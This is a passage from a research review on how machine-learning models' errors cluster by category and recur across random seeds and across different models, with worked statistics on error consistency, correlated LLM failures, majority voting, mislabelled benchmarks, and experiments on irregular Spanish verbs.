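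### One hundred copies on harder sentences

The strongest evidence against the same errors returning comes from the same 100 copies of BERT. McCoy and colleagues also tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes the shortcut of assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its own words. In each example below, the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise. Random guessing would score 50%.

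| Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% |
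| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Accuracy on sentences with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, although the copies scored almost the same on the standard test. A researcher who tested only one copy could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes word order into account, depending on the copy. The average accuracy was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors could produce that much variation only if the category had about five items, and the HANS category has far more.

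The error rate on swapped sentences varied widely between copies, but other categories barely changed. All 100 copies got at least 96% of the passives wrong. Even the best copy got 34% of the swapped sentences wrong, and the lowest error rate in the table is 24%, compared with about 16% on the standard test. The severity of a cluster can therefore depend heavily on the seed, but the clusters did not disappear in these results.

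The good and bad copies also differ internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst copies on this kind of sentence and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group hardly affected accuracy on MNLI, but joining copies from different groups lowered it significantly if the join came more than three quarters of the way through the network. The copies within each group evidently processed sentences in a similar way. Because the experiment compared only the extremes, it can't show whether all 100 copies fall into two groups or form a continuous range.

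### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports similar variation in vision, medicine and language. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Because the training data don't single out one of these models, the random seed can determine which one the procedure produces.

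They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the wrong solution scores better on the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. A model that learns to rely on ink will score better on such photographs than one that doesn't, so retraining should produce the same fault.

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with 50 seeds and tested it on altered photographs:

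| Photographs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Accuracy on pixelated images varied 24 times as much between runs as accuracy on unaltered ones. But the average error rate was 80%, so even a run several standard deviations better than average would still do very badly. The same category can therefore show both a persistent cluster of errors and underspecification.

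The effect was smaller in the medical results. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be due to chance in a test that accounted for the difference in sample size (p = 0.007).

Ten copies of a skin-disease model appeared to vary more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. D'Amour and colleagues ran a permutation test and found that the variation was consistent with noise for three of the four skin types they tested. For type IV, the p-value was 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. They describe these results as exploratory.

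For language, they pretrained BERT from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while results on HANS and on tests of negation, spelling errors and numerical reasoning varied much more. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the results. Success on one of these tests was usually only weakly related to success on another, so there may be no single "good" seed.

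### How much variation is noise

Some variation between runs does not reflect model quality, because a finite test set will favour some runs by luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in accuracy on the 10,000 test images. When Jordan split the test images in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so choosing a lucky seed gained almost nothing.

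Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If an error on one image says nothing about whether the same run will fail on another, the variance of the test-set error rate is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for CIFAR-10, and the observed figure was 0.149. Jordan proves that the observed variance minus the predicted variance, multiplied by n/(n − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the runs' true error rates, which are their error rates on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation of the true rates was only 0.033 points.

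Errors can be independent in this sense and still cluster, because each image has its own εᵢ. Suppose a category has 100 items with an average εᵢ of 0.5. Its error rate will be around 50% in every run, with a standard deviation of at most 5 points. If every item fails in half the runs, the failing items change from run to run and the repeat rate is 50%. If half the items always fail and the rest never do, the repeat rate is 100%. Jordan's result therefore supports the view that a category's error rate persists across runs on ordinary test data, whichever items fail.

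An analyst can apply the same formula to one category by counting only its items. An observed variance clearly above the predicted one would mean that the seed changes how well the model handles the category as a whole. The plain estimate of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) from R runs is too small on average, and multiplying it by R/(R − 1) corrects this.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases:

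| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

About 7% of the variance in BERT-Base's scores between runs reflected real differences between the trained models, compared with 86% for BERT-Large, whose fine-tuning was unstable. Rerunning BERT-Base many times and keeping the run with the best score would therefore mostly select a lucky run, but doing the same with BERT-Large could find a better model.

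The other exception was test data that differed from the training data. For networks trained on ImageNet, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. This fits the results on HANS and on altered photographs, which also differed from the training data. Jordan's findings therefore conflict less with those of McCoy and D'Amour than they seem to.

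### Different prompts and more recent models

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the examples in its prompt. In *Prompting Language Models for Linguistic Structure*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) used GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, to label words in sentences. They repeated each task with five sets of ten example sentences, then compared the runs' confusion matrices, which record how often the model gives one label in place of another. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.77 for parts of speech, 0.83 for names and 0.88 for dividing sentences into phrases. For a version with 2.7 billion weights, the correlations were between 0.64 and 0.71.

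These figures show that the kinds of mistake are fairly stable when the prompt changes. Every run used the same trained weights, so the figures don't show whether the mistakes would return with a new seed. They also don't show whether the same words failed each time. Part of the correlation may come from pairs of labels that a model would hardly ever confuse, such as "punctuation" and "verb".

Training many copies of a large model is expensive, so recent studies often use only three seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training set-ups. It converts accuracy to a score from 0 to 1 and reports a median difference of 0.020 between the best and worst seeds, with 90% of the differences at or below 0.160. But the conversion shrinks differences between accuracies below 50%. Seeds with accuracies of 10% and 40% would differ by only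 0.013 in score, while seeds at 60% and 90% would differ by 0.59. The measure could therefore miss large differences between seeds within the most severe clusters.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial sequences improves a language model. For every category of ordinary task, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds. On BLiMP, the minimal-pair benchmark, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, but the scores of models without the extra training differed by 1.6 points across seeds, so the effect on grammar could easily be due to the seed.

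Some aspects of a model's behaviour can vary much more across seeds than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), models trained to reason in Greek always did so with all three seeds, and the length of their reasoning barely changed, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Missing answer lines could raise a model's error rate in every category.

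### When clusters return

Error clusters may recur where the training data favour one wrong answer and vary where the data leave the choice open, which would reconcile these findings. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis come closest to testing this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024). They trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each version of the data.

The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler but wrong rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, producing "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In all the training questions, the two rules gave the same answer. The researchers varied only a second set of sentences, which the model had to repeat unchanged:

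| Sentences to repeat | Result on questions where the rules differ |
|---|---|
| None | All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule |
| Only sentences with no clause between subject and verb | All 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule |
| Only sentences with a clause between subject and verb | Runs strongly favoured the correct rule |
| A mixture of both | Stable runs scored about 0% or 100%, and others fluctuated during training |

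Every run scored perfectly on ordinary test questions. The experiment supports the main idea, since changing the data turned a failure in every run into one that depended on the seed. But when there were no sentences to repeat, the data favoured neither rule, and all 50 runs still failed. Data that favours neither rule therefore isn't enough to make the outcome vary between seeds. The model's tendency towards simpler rules also matters, and the seed seems to decide the outcome only when that tendency and the data are fairly evenly balanced.

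Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar pattern with larger models. They replaced the last layer of Qwen2.5 models with random weights, then trained 80 versions on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions of the model with half a billion weights scored near zero because they didn't produce valid answers. At 10%, some still failed, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around that level or better. A model with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached that level with only 10% questions. The seed mattered most at proportions between those where nearly every run failed and those where every run succeeded.

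*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect of size on a task that required repeating an earlier sequence. Some smaller models never learned the task, but at 160 million and 410 million weights, the models trained from all ten seeds did. Larger models aren't always more consistent, though. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the question task, networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, while those with six layers either succeeded completely or failed completely.

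The reconciliation is harder to test on natural data. For HANS, someone would have to count the training pairs of each sentence type that contradict the shortcut, then use those counts to predict which types vary across seeds. For Japanese, if the reconciliation is right, failures on verbs ending in -eru, like *shaberu*, should return with every seed, but Zhang's five runs don't test this cleanly because they changed the test verbs as well as the seed.

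Such tests also need enough runs. If a category fails badly in 10% of runs, a test with five seeds has a 59% chance of missing the problem, and 29 seeds are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A cluster that appears in five runs out of five could still be absent from as many as 45% of all possible runs, at 95% confidence. If it appears in 100 runs out of 100, as with the passives in HANS, that limit falls to 3%.

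## Whether different models fail on the same inputs

Retraining a model with a new seed keeps the architecture and usually the training data. Replacing the model with another design or another company's product is a stricter test of whether an error cluster persists. If the replacement fails on the same inputs, switching models won't remove the cluster, and a second model is a poor check on the first.

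### Agreement that comes from being right

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two models give the same answer, is the obvious measure, but it rises with accuracy even when the models' errors are unrelated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. They grouped the models by raw agreement and found that the strongest formed a tight group while the two weakest stood apart. They concluded that models cluster by capability and not by company.

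The two most accurate models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (86.9%), would give the same answer to about 79% of the questions even if their errors were unrelated, nearly always because both were right. The two least accurate (58.4% and 57.7%) would agree on about 40%, so unrelated errors would have produced much the same grouping.

Error consistency removes the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for comparing human raters. It records only whether each answer is right. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and unrelated errors, both are right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both are wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is therefore

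expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Observed agreement can exceed this by at most 1 − expected, and κ is the fraction of that room that the models use:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A κ of 0 means the agreement that chance predicts, and 1 means that the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items. Suppose two models are each 95% accurate on 1,000 items and share 30 errors:

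| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 930 | 20 |
| Model 1 wrong | 20 | 30 |

Observed agreement is 0.96 and expected agreement is 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905, so κ = 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. If the models' errors were independent, they would share 2.5 errors on average. Even if the models had shared no errors, raw agreement would have been 90%, so the 96% figure is not very informative.

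For two models with the same error rate e, the formula reduces to (r − e) / (1 − e), where r is the repeat rate (60% in the table). The repeat rate of at least 78% for the 100 copies of BERT corresponds to a κ of at least 0.74. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) offers another interpretation of κ, as a probability of copying. If Model 2 copied Model 1's success or failure on 58% of the items and answered independently on the rest, κ would be about 0.58.

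The same paper points out that κ still depends on the two models' accuracies. It is undefined when both models are perfect, and it can't reach 1 when one model is more accurate than the other. The estimate of κ is also less precise than one would expect from the total number of items. In the example, one or both models fail on only 70 items, so a rough 95% interval for κ runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Two different models, like two seeds of one model, can have a higher κ because both fail often in the same category, even if they fail on the same items within it no more often than chance would predict. Suppose each model makes 50 errors, with 30 falling at random among the 50 items in one category and the other 20 scattered across the rest of the test set. Then κ would be about 0.34 overall but about zero within the category.

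### Image networks before 2021

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks trained on ImageNet with human observers on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than people did with each other. On the shape-and-texture pictures, agreement (κ) averaged 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system.

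The highest κ among 120 pairs of models, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and in how their layers connect. Chance probably inflated this value, since it was the maximum of many and was measured on only 160 line drawings, but agreement between families was generally high. On the shape-and-texture pictures, the shape counted as the correct answer. Networks of that period tended to classify by texture, so they would all have failed on the pictures where the two conflicted. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar errors don't prove that two systems use the same strategy, even though systems with the same strategy must make similar errors.

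Different networks also tend to learn images in a similar order. For *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained many copies of several architectures on ImageNet and scored each image by how early and how reliably the copies learned it. The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, a much weaker design. Averaging the scores over at least six copies removed much of the noise that would lower the correlation between two single networks.

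ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn, then learned others, so AlexNet also failed on most of the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. κ understates this kind of overlap because the networks had different error rates, 45% for AlexNet and 24% for ResNet-50. Even if AlexNet had failed on every picture that ResNet-50 failed on, κ would have been only 0.56.

The shared order disappeared when the task was to separate two heavily overlapping clouds of random points, and when the researchers gave real pictures random labels. It mostly disappeared on artificial striped patches, but partly returned by the end of training. AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules and uses no neural network, learned a set of small photographs in a rather different order from the networks (correlation 0.35). So the order depends on both the data and the learning method. Hacohen and colleagues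 found no natural dataset that networks learned in different orders, but they leave open what makes a picture easy.

### The same wrong answer

Two models that give different wrong answers count as agreeing under κ. With multiple-choice questions, researchers can also ask how often two models choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for two public leaderboards:

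| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because most questions in the first set have ten options and those in the second have four. Every pair in the first set and 97.5% of pairs in the second exceeded chance.

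When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company and, where they had the data, for architecture and size. On HELM, their regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. This measure doesn't include how often both models fail, so a pair with only ten joint errors could score 100%.

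Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two aspects in one measure, which they call CAPA. It has the same form as κ but defines both terms differently. Observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns. For questions with m options, expected agreement is

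p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1),

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right option. The division by m − 1 reflects the assumption that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

If the two models with 30 shared errors answer four-option questions with full confidence in every answer, their CAPA depends on how often they choose the same wrong option. It is 0.59 if they do so on all 30 shared errors, 0.46 if they do so on 18, and 0.28 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.58 in all three cases. With two options per question, the two measures are equal because each question has only one wrong option.

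Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend also appeared within individual categories of both benchmarks. The models were all openly available and from early 2025 or before, but newer results are consistent with this trend.

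In the Colombian law test, models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not be comparable to the 60% on HELM, which also had four options. If the 87% is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, two models choosing wrong options at random would average 67%, and a question that only one model failed would count as 100%. The 60% is the rate of agreement between pairs of models, which would be 33% if they chose wrong options at random.

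### Results from newer models

Some wrong options attract many models, so models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question. For each pair of models, it used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. Pairs still agreed more than this estimate on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike, as measured by text compression, and 0.09 for the least alike.

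These numbers are modest, but the baseline can lead them to understate or overstate shared failure. It treats agreement on any mistake that all models favour as expected, so the numbers leave out a kind of shared failure that a user might worry about. It also assumes that each model's chance of error is the same on every question in a benchmark, so ordinary differences in difficulty count as excess agreement.

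Language models increasingly grade other models' work, and their grading errors overlap too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models chose the better of two responses from the RewardBench benchmark. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and openly available ones was 0.07. (For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals κ.) Adjusting for each item's difficulty for the openly available models barely changed the 0.42. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the correlation.

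*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. This is weaker evidence of shared failures than it seems, because if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, as is usual, two models' errors on a question both include the same outcome and can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen and two forecasters pick unrelated numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. A fair comparison between models and people would require people to answer the same questions.

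*HyperBrowseComp* (October 2026), a test of web research, provides clearer evidence. Five systems with built-in search all failed on the same 244 of its 423 questions, and another 49 were each answered by exactly one system. If the systems had failed independently, 244 questions with no success would imply at least 142 with exactly one, whatever each system's accuracy. Instead, the systems tended to succeed and fail on the same questions.

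### Why a majority vote can lose

People often ask several models and take the most common answer, hoping that errors will cancel out. In the Colombian test, the 15 models averaged 0.746 and a vote of all 15 scored 0.843, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905. If the models' errors were unrelated, a majority of the 15 would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered the vote's score by roughly 14 points.

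The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, which matters to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. It also weighted the weakest models' answers the same as the strongest models'. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, examined all 455 trios of 15 models. On average, a trio's vote scored 10 points below its best member on hard questions and 2 points below on an easier mix. Among models of similar quality, however, votes across different models beat votes over repeated answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best three-judge jury scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost.

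The design effect gives a rough idea of what correlated votes are worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it to show that eight votes with an average error correlation of 0.3 carry as much information as 2.6 independent ones. But an average correlation can't determine how a vote will turn out, as Chen proves for any group of three or more. Consider two trios of models answering four yes/no questions:

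| Question | Models wrong in the first trio | Models wrong in the second trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both trios, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares one error, the number expected by chance, so κ is 0 for all pairs. Yet the first trio's vote is right on one question, while the second trio's is right on three. All three models in the second trio get the remaining question wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers could get it right.

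Chen counts how often every model fails at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). That was about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs of models. On GPQA-Diamond, each of 130 multiple-choice questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen asked 79 of these questions without answer options, every model failed on the same ten (12.7%).

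Multiple-choice questions hide joint failures because at least one model usually guesses right. If 15 models guess at random among four options, at least one is right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues report that at least one of their models was right on 98.4% of the questions and infer that the models collectively know the answers. The figure doesn't support that inference, since random guessing by 15 models would do as well.

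### Shared errors without a shared weakness

Wrong gold labels can make good models agree on answers that are marked wrong, as they did with the two inflection systems. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) looked at 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that all the models got wrong. On seven questions, 36 or 37 of the models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. In six of those seven, the gold label was wrong or more than one option was right. The models' answers varied more on the other questions they all missed, and Bradley thinks most labels are correct.

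Even a few bad labels can raise κ substantially when models are accurate. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong, every model gives the true answer to those items, and the models' real errors are unrelated. For two models with recorded accuracies of 60%, κ would be 0.03. For two models at 95%, it would be 0.39, because the bad labels now account for two fifths of their recorded errors. More accurate models would therefore appear to fail more alike, even though they shared no weaknesses.

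Wrong labels probably explain little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since they chose benchmarks on which models were far from perfect accuracy. They are a bigger concern for the leading judges on RewardBench. If a label is obviously wrong, the openly available judges would also be marked wrong for answering correctly, so the adjustment for difficulty should have removed much of the effect. If a label is subtly wrong, only the best judges would answer correctly and be marked wrong, and the adjustment would not remove that effect.

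Attractive wrong options have a similar effect. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the passages they referred to. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Sometimes it kept its preference even when Bradley gave it only the options, without the question. If several models find the same option plausible, their agreement partly reflects how the question writer chose the options, and the models may not agree when they answer the same question in free form.

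Every model also fails when it lacks the information needed to answer. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that, according to Manrique and colleagues, came after the models' training data. One of the ten had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". Replacing the model would not help with these questions, just as it would not help with Japanese verbs in hiragana.

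Models can also make the same errors because they are related. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extends the other to read images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, or all but about four of some 3,100 questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between these two models, but testing both adds almost nothing to testing one. In their regressions, a shared company raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8, so most of the agreement beyond chance has some other source.

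### Shared items or a shared category

Most of this research shows that models fail on the same items or give the same answers, but doesn't identify what the failed inputs have in common. This applies to the work of Geirhos, Hacohen, Kim, Tieman, Markou and their colleagues. Chen's experiment with GPQA identifies a format that exposes joint failures, but doesn't show which questions produce them.

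*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) calculates what share of a system's errors falls in each of 16 classes, such as cars or dogs, and measures how much these shares differ between two systems. It compares a Transformer and a ResNet, the older type of network, with people. On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, the Transformer's errors were distributed over the classes more like people's than the ResNet's were. When the comparison also counted what each class was mistaken for, the ResNet was closer to people.

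This is closer to what an analyst of error clusters needs, but a small distance doesn't show that a cluster exists. For example, if all classes are the same size and two models have the same error rate in every class, the distance is zero even though neither model has a cluster.

In the Colombian test, the models averaged 71% on procedural and administrative law and 81% on labour law. The 29% error rate in procedural and administrative law, against 25% overall, gives a disparity ratio of only 1.14, so legal area explains few of the shared failures. Question category may explain more in *HyperBrowseComp*, where all five systems were especially likely to fail together on questions that involve plots, graphs or images, and on questions about games or food and drink. German and Indonesian questions also had high failure rates, but the paper notes that they may simply be harder.

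*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) identifies the most specific category of shared errors. Fukui asked four models from different companies the same ten yes/no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write the script from right to left. All four models were wrong on 172 items. If their errors had been independent, their overall accuracies would predict about five or six such items. Questions about whether a script is used for religion made up 10.6% of the items but 75 of the 172 joint errors, which is 4.1 times their share of the items. In all 75 cases, the models answered yes where the gold label was no.

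Fukui attributes this to training text that focuses on the sacred uses of unfamiliar scripts. The labels are a simpler explanation for at least some of the errors. Fukui acknowledges that informed people could disagree about this feature, but defends the label for scripts such as Manchu by saying they are not primarily religious. A script can be used for religion without being primarily religious, so the models may have answered the question correctly as it was worded. Without that feature, 97 joint errors remain, and the models still over- and underestimate the other nine features in very similar ways (average correlations of 0.87 and 0.94). About a fifth of the 97 errors concern whether a script began as pictures. Specialists would have to recheck those labels before anyone could call these errors a cluster.

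Fukui also finds that the models are much more alike in which features they get wrong (correlations of 0.86 to 0.98) than in which scripts they do well on (0.37 to 0.58). Each feature's score is based on up to 300 answers and each script's on at most ten, so random error lowers the script correlations far more. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that models fail on the same categories more than on the same items.

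The Colombian data could provide a cleaner test. Manrique and colleagues suspect that models avoid options such as "both" and "none of the above", because one of these was the right answer to two of the five questions that all 15 models got wrong. Counting each model's errors on every question with this kind of right answer would show whether the errors form a cluster and how many of the 15 models share it.

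## Why errors gather in particular categories

A model may get *shaberu* wrong because it has seen few verbs like it, because most verbs with the same ending follow another pattern, or because the spelling doesn't show the verb's class. Since all three explanations fit the same errors, researchers have to change one factor, retrain the model and see whether the errors change as predicted.

### Five explanations and how to test them

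| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data has too few examples of the category | Add examples and keep everything else the same | The category's error rate falls |
| A similar but commoner pattern prevails | Remove examples of the commoner pattern without adding any of the rare one | The error rate falls, and fewer wrong answers follow the commoner pattern |
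| The input lacks necessary information | Add that information to the input | The error rate falls, although more data of the old kind did not help |
| The architecture or the encoding of the input favours some answers | Keep the data and change the design | The error rate changes |
| A shortcut works on most of the training data | Change the data so that the shortcut fails more often | The error rate falls on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |

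Competing patterns and shortcuts are closely related, since both lead the model to answers that are usually right. A competing pattern is a real rule for similar items, such as the one other Japanese verbs in -eru follow, whereas a shortcut relies on something that tends to accompany the right answer, such as the background of a photograph.

Several explanations can hold at once. For the Japanese verbs, the model lacks the information it needs, so its output follows the more common pattern. Explanations can also be hard to test separately. In a training set of fixed size, adding rare verbs means removing common ones, so an improvement would fit the explanation in either of the first two rows.

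### An irregular pattern in Spanish

The Spanish verb *poner* ("to put") has the stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and in all the present subjunctive forms, such as *ponga*. The other present forms have *pon-*, as in *pones* ("you put"). Linguists call this pattern L-shaped, after the shape the irregular forms make in a conjugation table. About 6% of the verbs in the dataset used here follow it.

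In *Frequency matters*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2024) trained a small Transformer to produce one form of a verb from two others. They varied the proportion of L-shaped verbs in the training set while keeping its size at about 233 verbs. None of the test verbs occurred in training.

| L-shaped share | L-shaped / other training verbs (approx.) | Accuracy, L-shaped | Accuracy, other verbs |
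|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 / 210 | 36.8% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 117 / 117 | 72.3% | 55.2% |
| 90% | 210 / 23 | 88.8% | 24.2% |

The L-shaped pattern isn't inherently harder for this model. With equal numbers of L-shaped and ordinary verbs, the model did better on the L-shaped ones. When ordinary verbs were scarce, it got three quarters of their forms wrong.

The wrong answers suggest competition, because when the model failed on an L-shaped verb, it often kept the consonant of the ordinary stem, for example [s] where the form needed [sk]. But the experiment can't separate the effect of competition from that of a shortage of examples, because every added L-shaped verb replaced an ordinary one. Keeping the 23 L-shaped verbs and cutting the ordinary ones from 210 to 23 would separate the two. If accuracy on L-shaped verbs then rose, competition would be at least part of the cause.

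The results also allow a rough test of missing information. Sometimes the two forms in the input already contained the stem that the model had to produce, and sometimes they didn't. These are the accuracies on L-shaped verbs when the requested form needed the irregular stem:

| Forms in the input | 10% L-shaped | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the irregular stem | 45.6% | 82.6% | 90.0% |
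| One has it | 40.3–40.6% | 76.2–80.5% | 89.5–92.0% |
| Neither has it | 30.4% | 59.8% | 87.1% |

Accuracy was 10 to 23 percentage points higher in the first two conditions when the input showed the stem. Showing it made almost no difference when nearly every training verb was L-shaped and the model could safely default to the irregular stem. But missing information can't explain all the errors. When 10% of training verbs were L-shaped and the requested form needed the ordinary stem, accuracy was 27.2% if neither input form showed that stem and 25.6% if both did.

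A follow-up, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney, 2026), compared five Transformer designs under the same three conditions, with 12 training runs for each combination of design and condition. A Transformer needs a position number for each letter to distinguish *pongo* from *gopon*. The input also includes grammatical tags, such as "first person singular indicative", which have no natural place in the sequence. Two of the designs numbered the tags along with the letters, and three gave every tag the same position.

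When 10% of the verbs in the data were L-shaped, the two designs that numbered the tags produced the right stem for 40% and 57% of L-shaped forms, and the other three did so for 68%, 71% and 75%. When 90% were L-shaped, all five designs reached 89–92%. Raising the share of L-shaped verbs therefore improved accuracy on these forms by about 15 to 50 points, depending on the design, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst designs from 35 points to about 3.

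Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues suggest that a fixed tag position compensates for scarce examples, but its advantage seems more specific to the L-shaped pattern. If it compensated for scarcity in general, it should also have helped with ordinary verbs when those were scarce, yet all five designs got only 27–31% of those verbs' stems right. Overall accuracy hid the failure on ordinary verbs because L-shaped verbs made up 90% of the test set, as they did in the training set. All five designs scored 81–83% overall but got only 24–29% of ordinary forms completely right.

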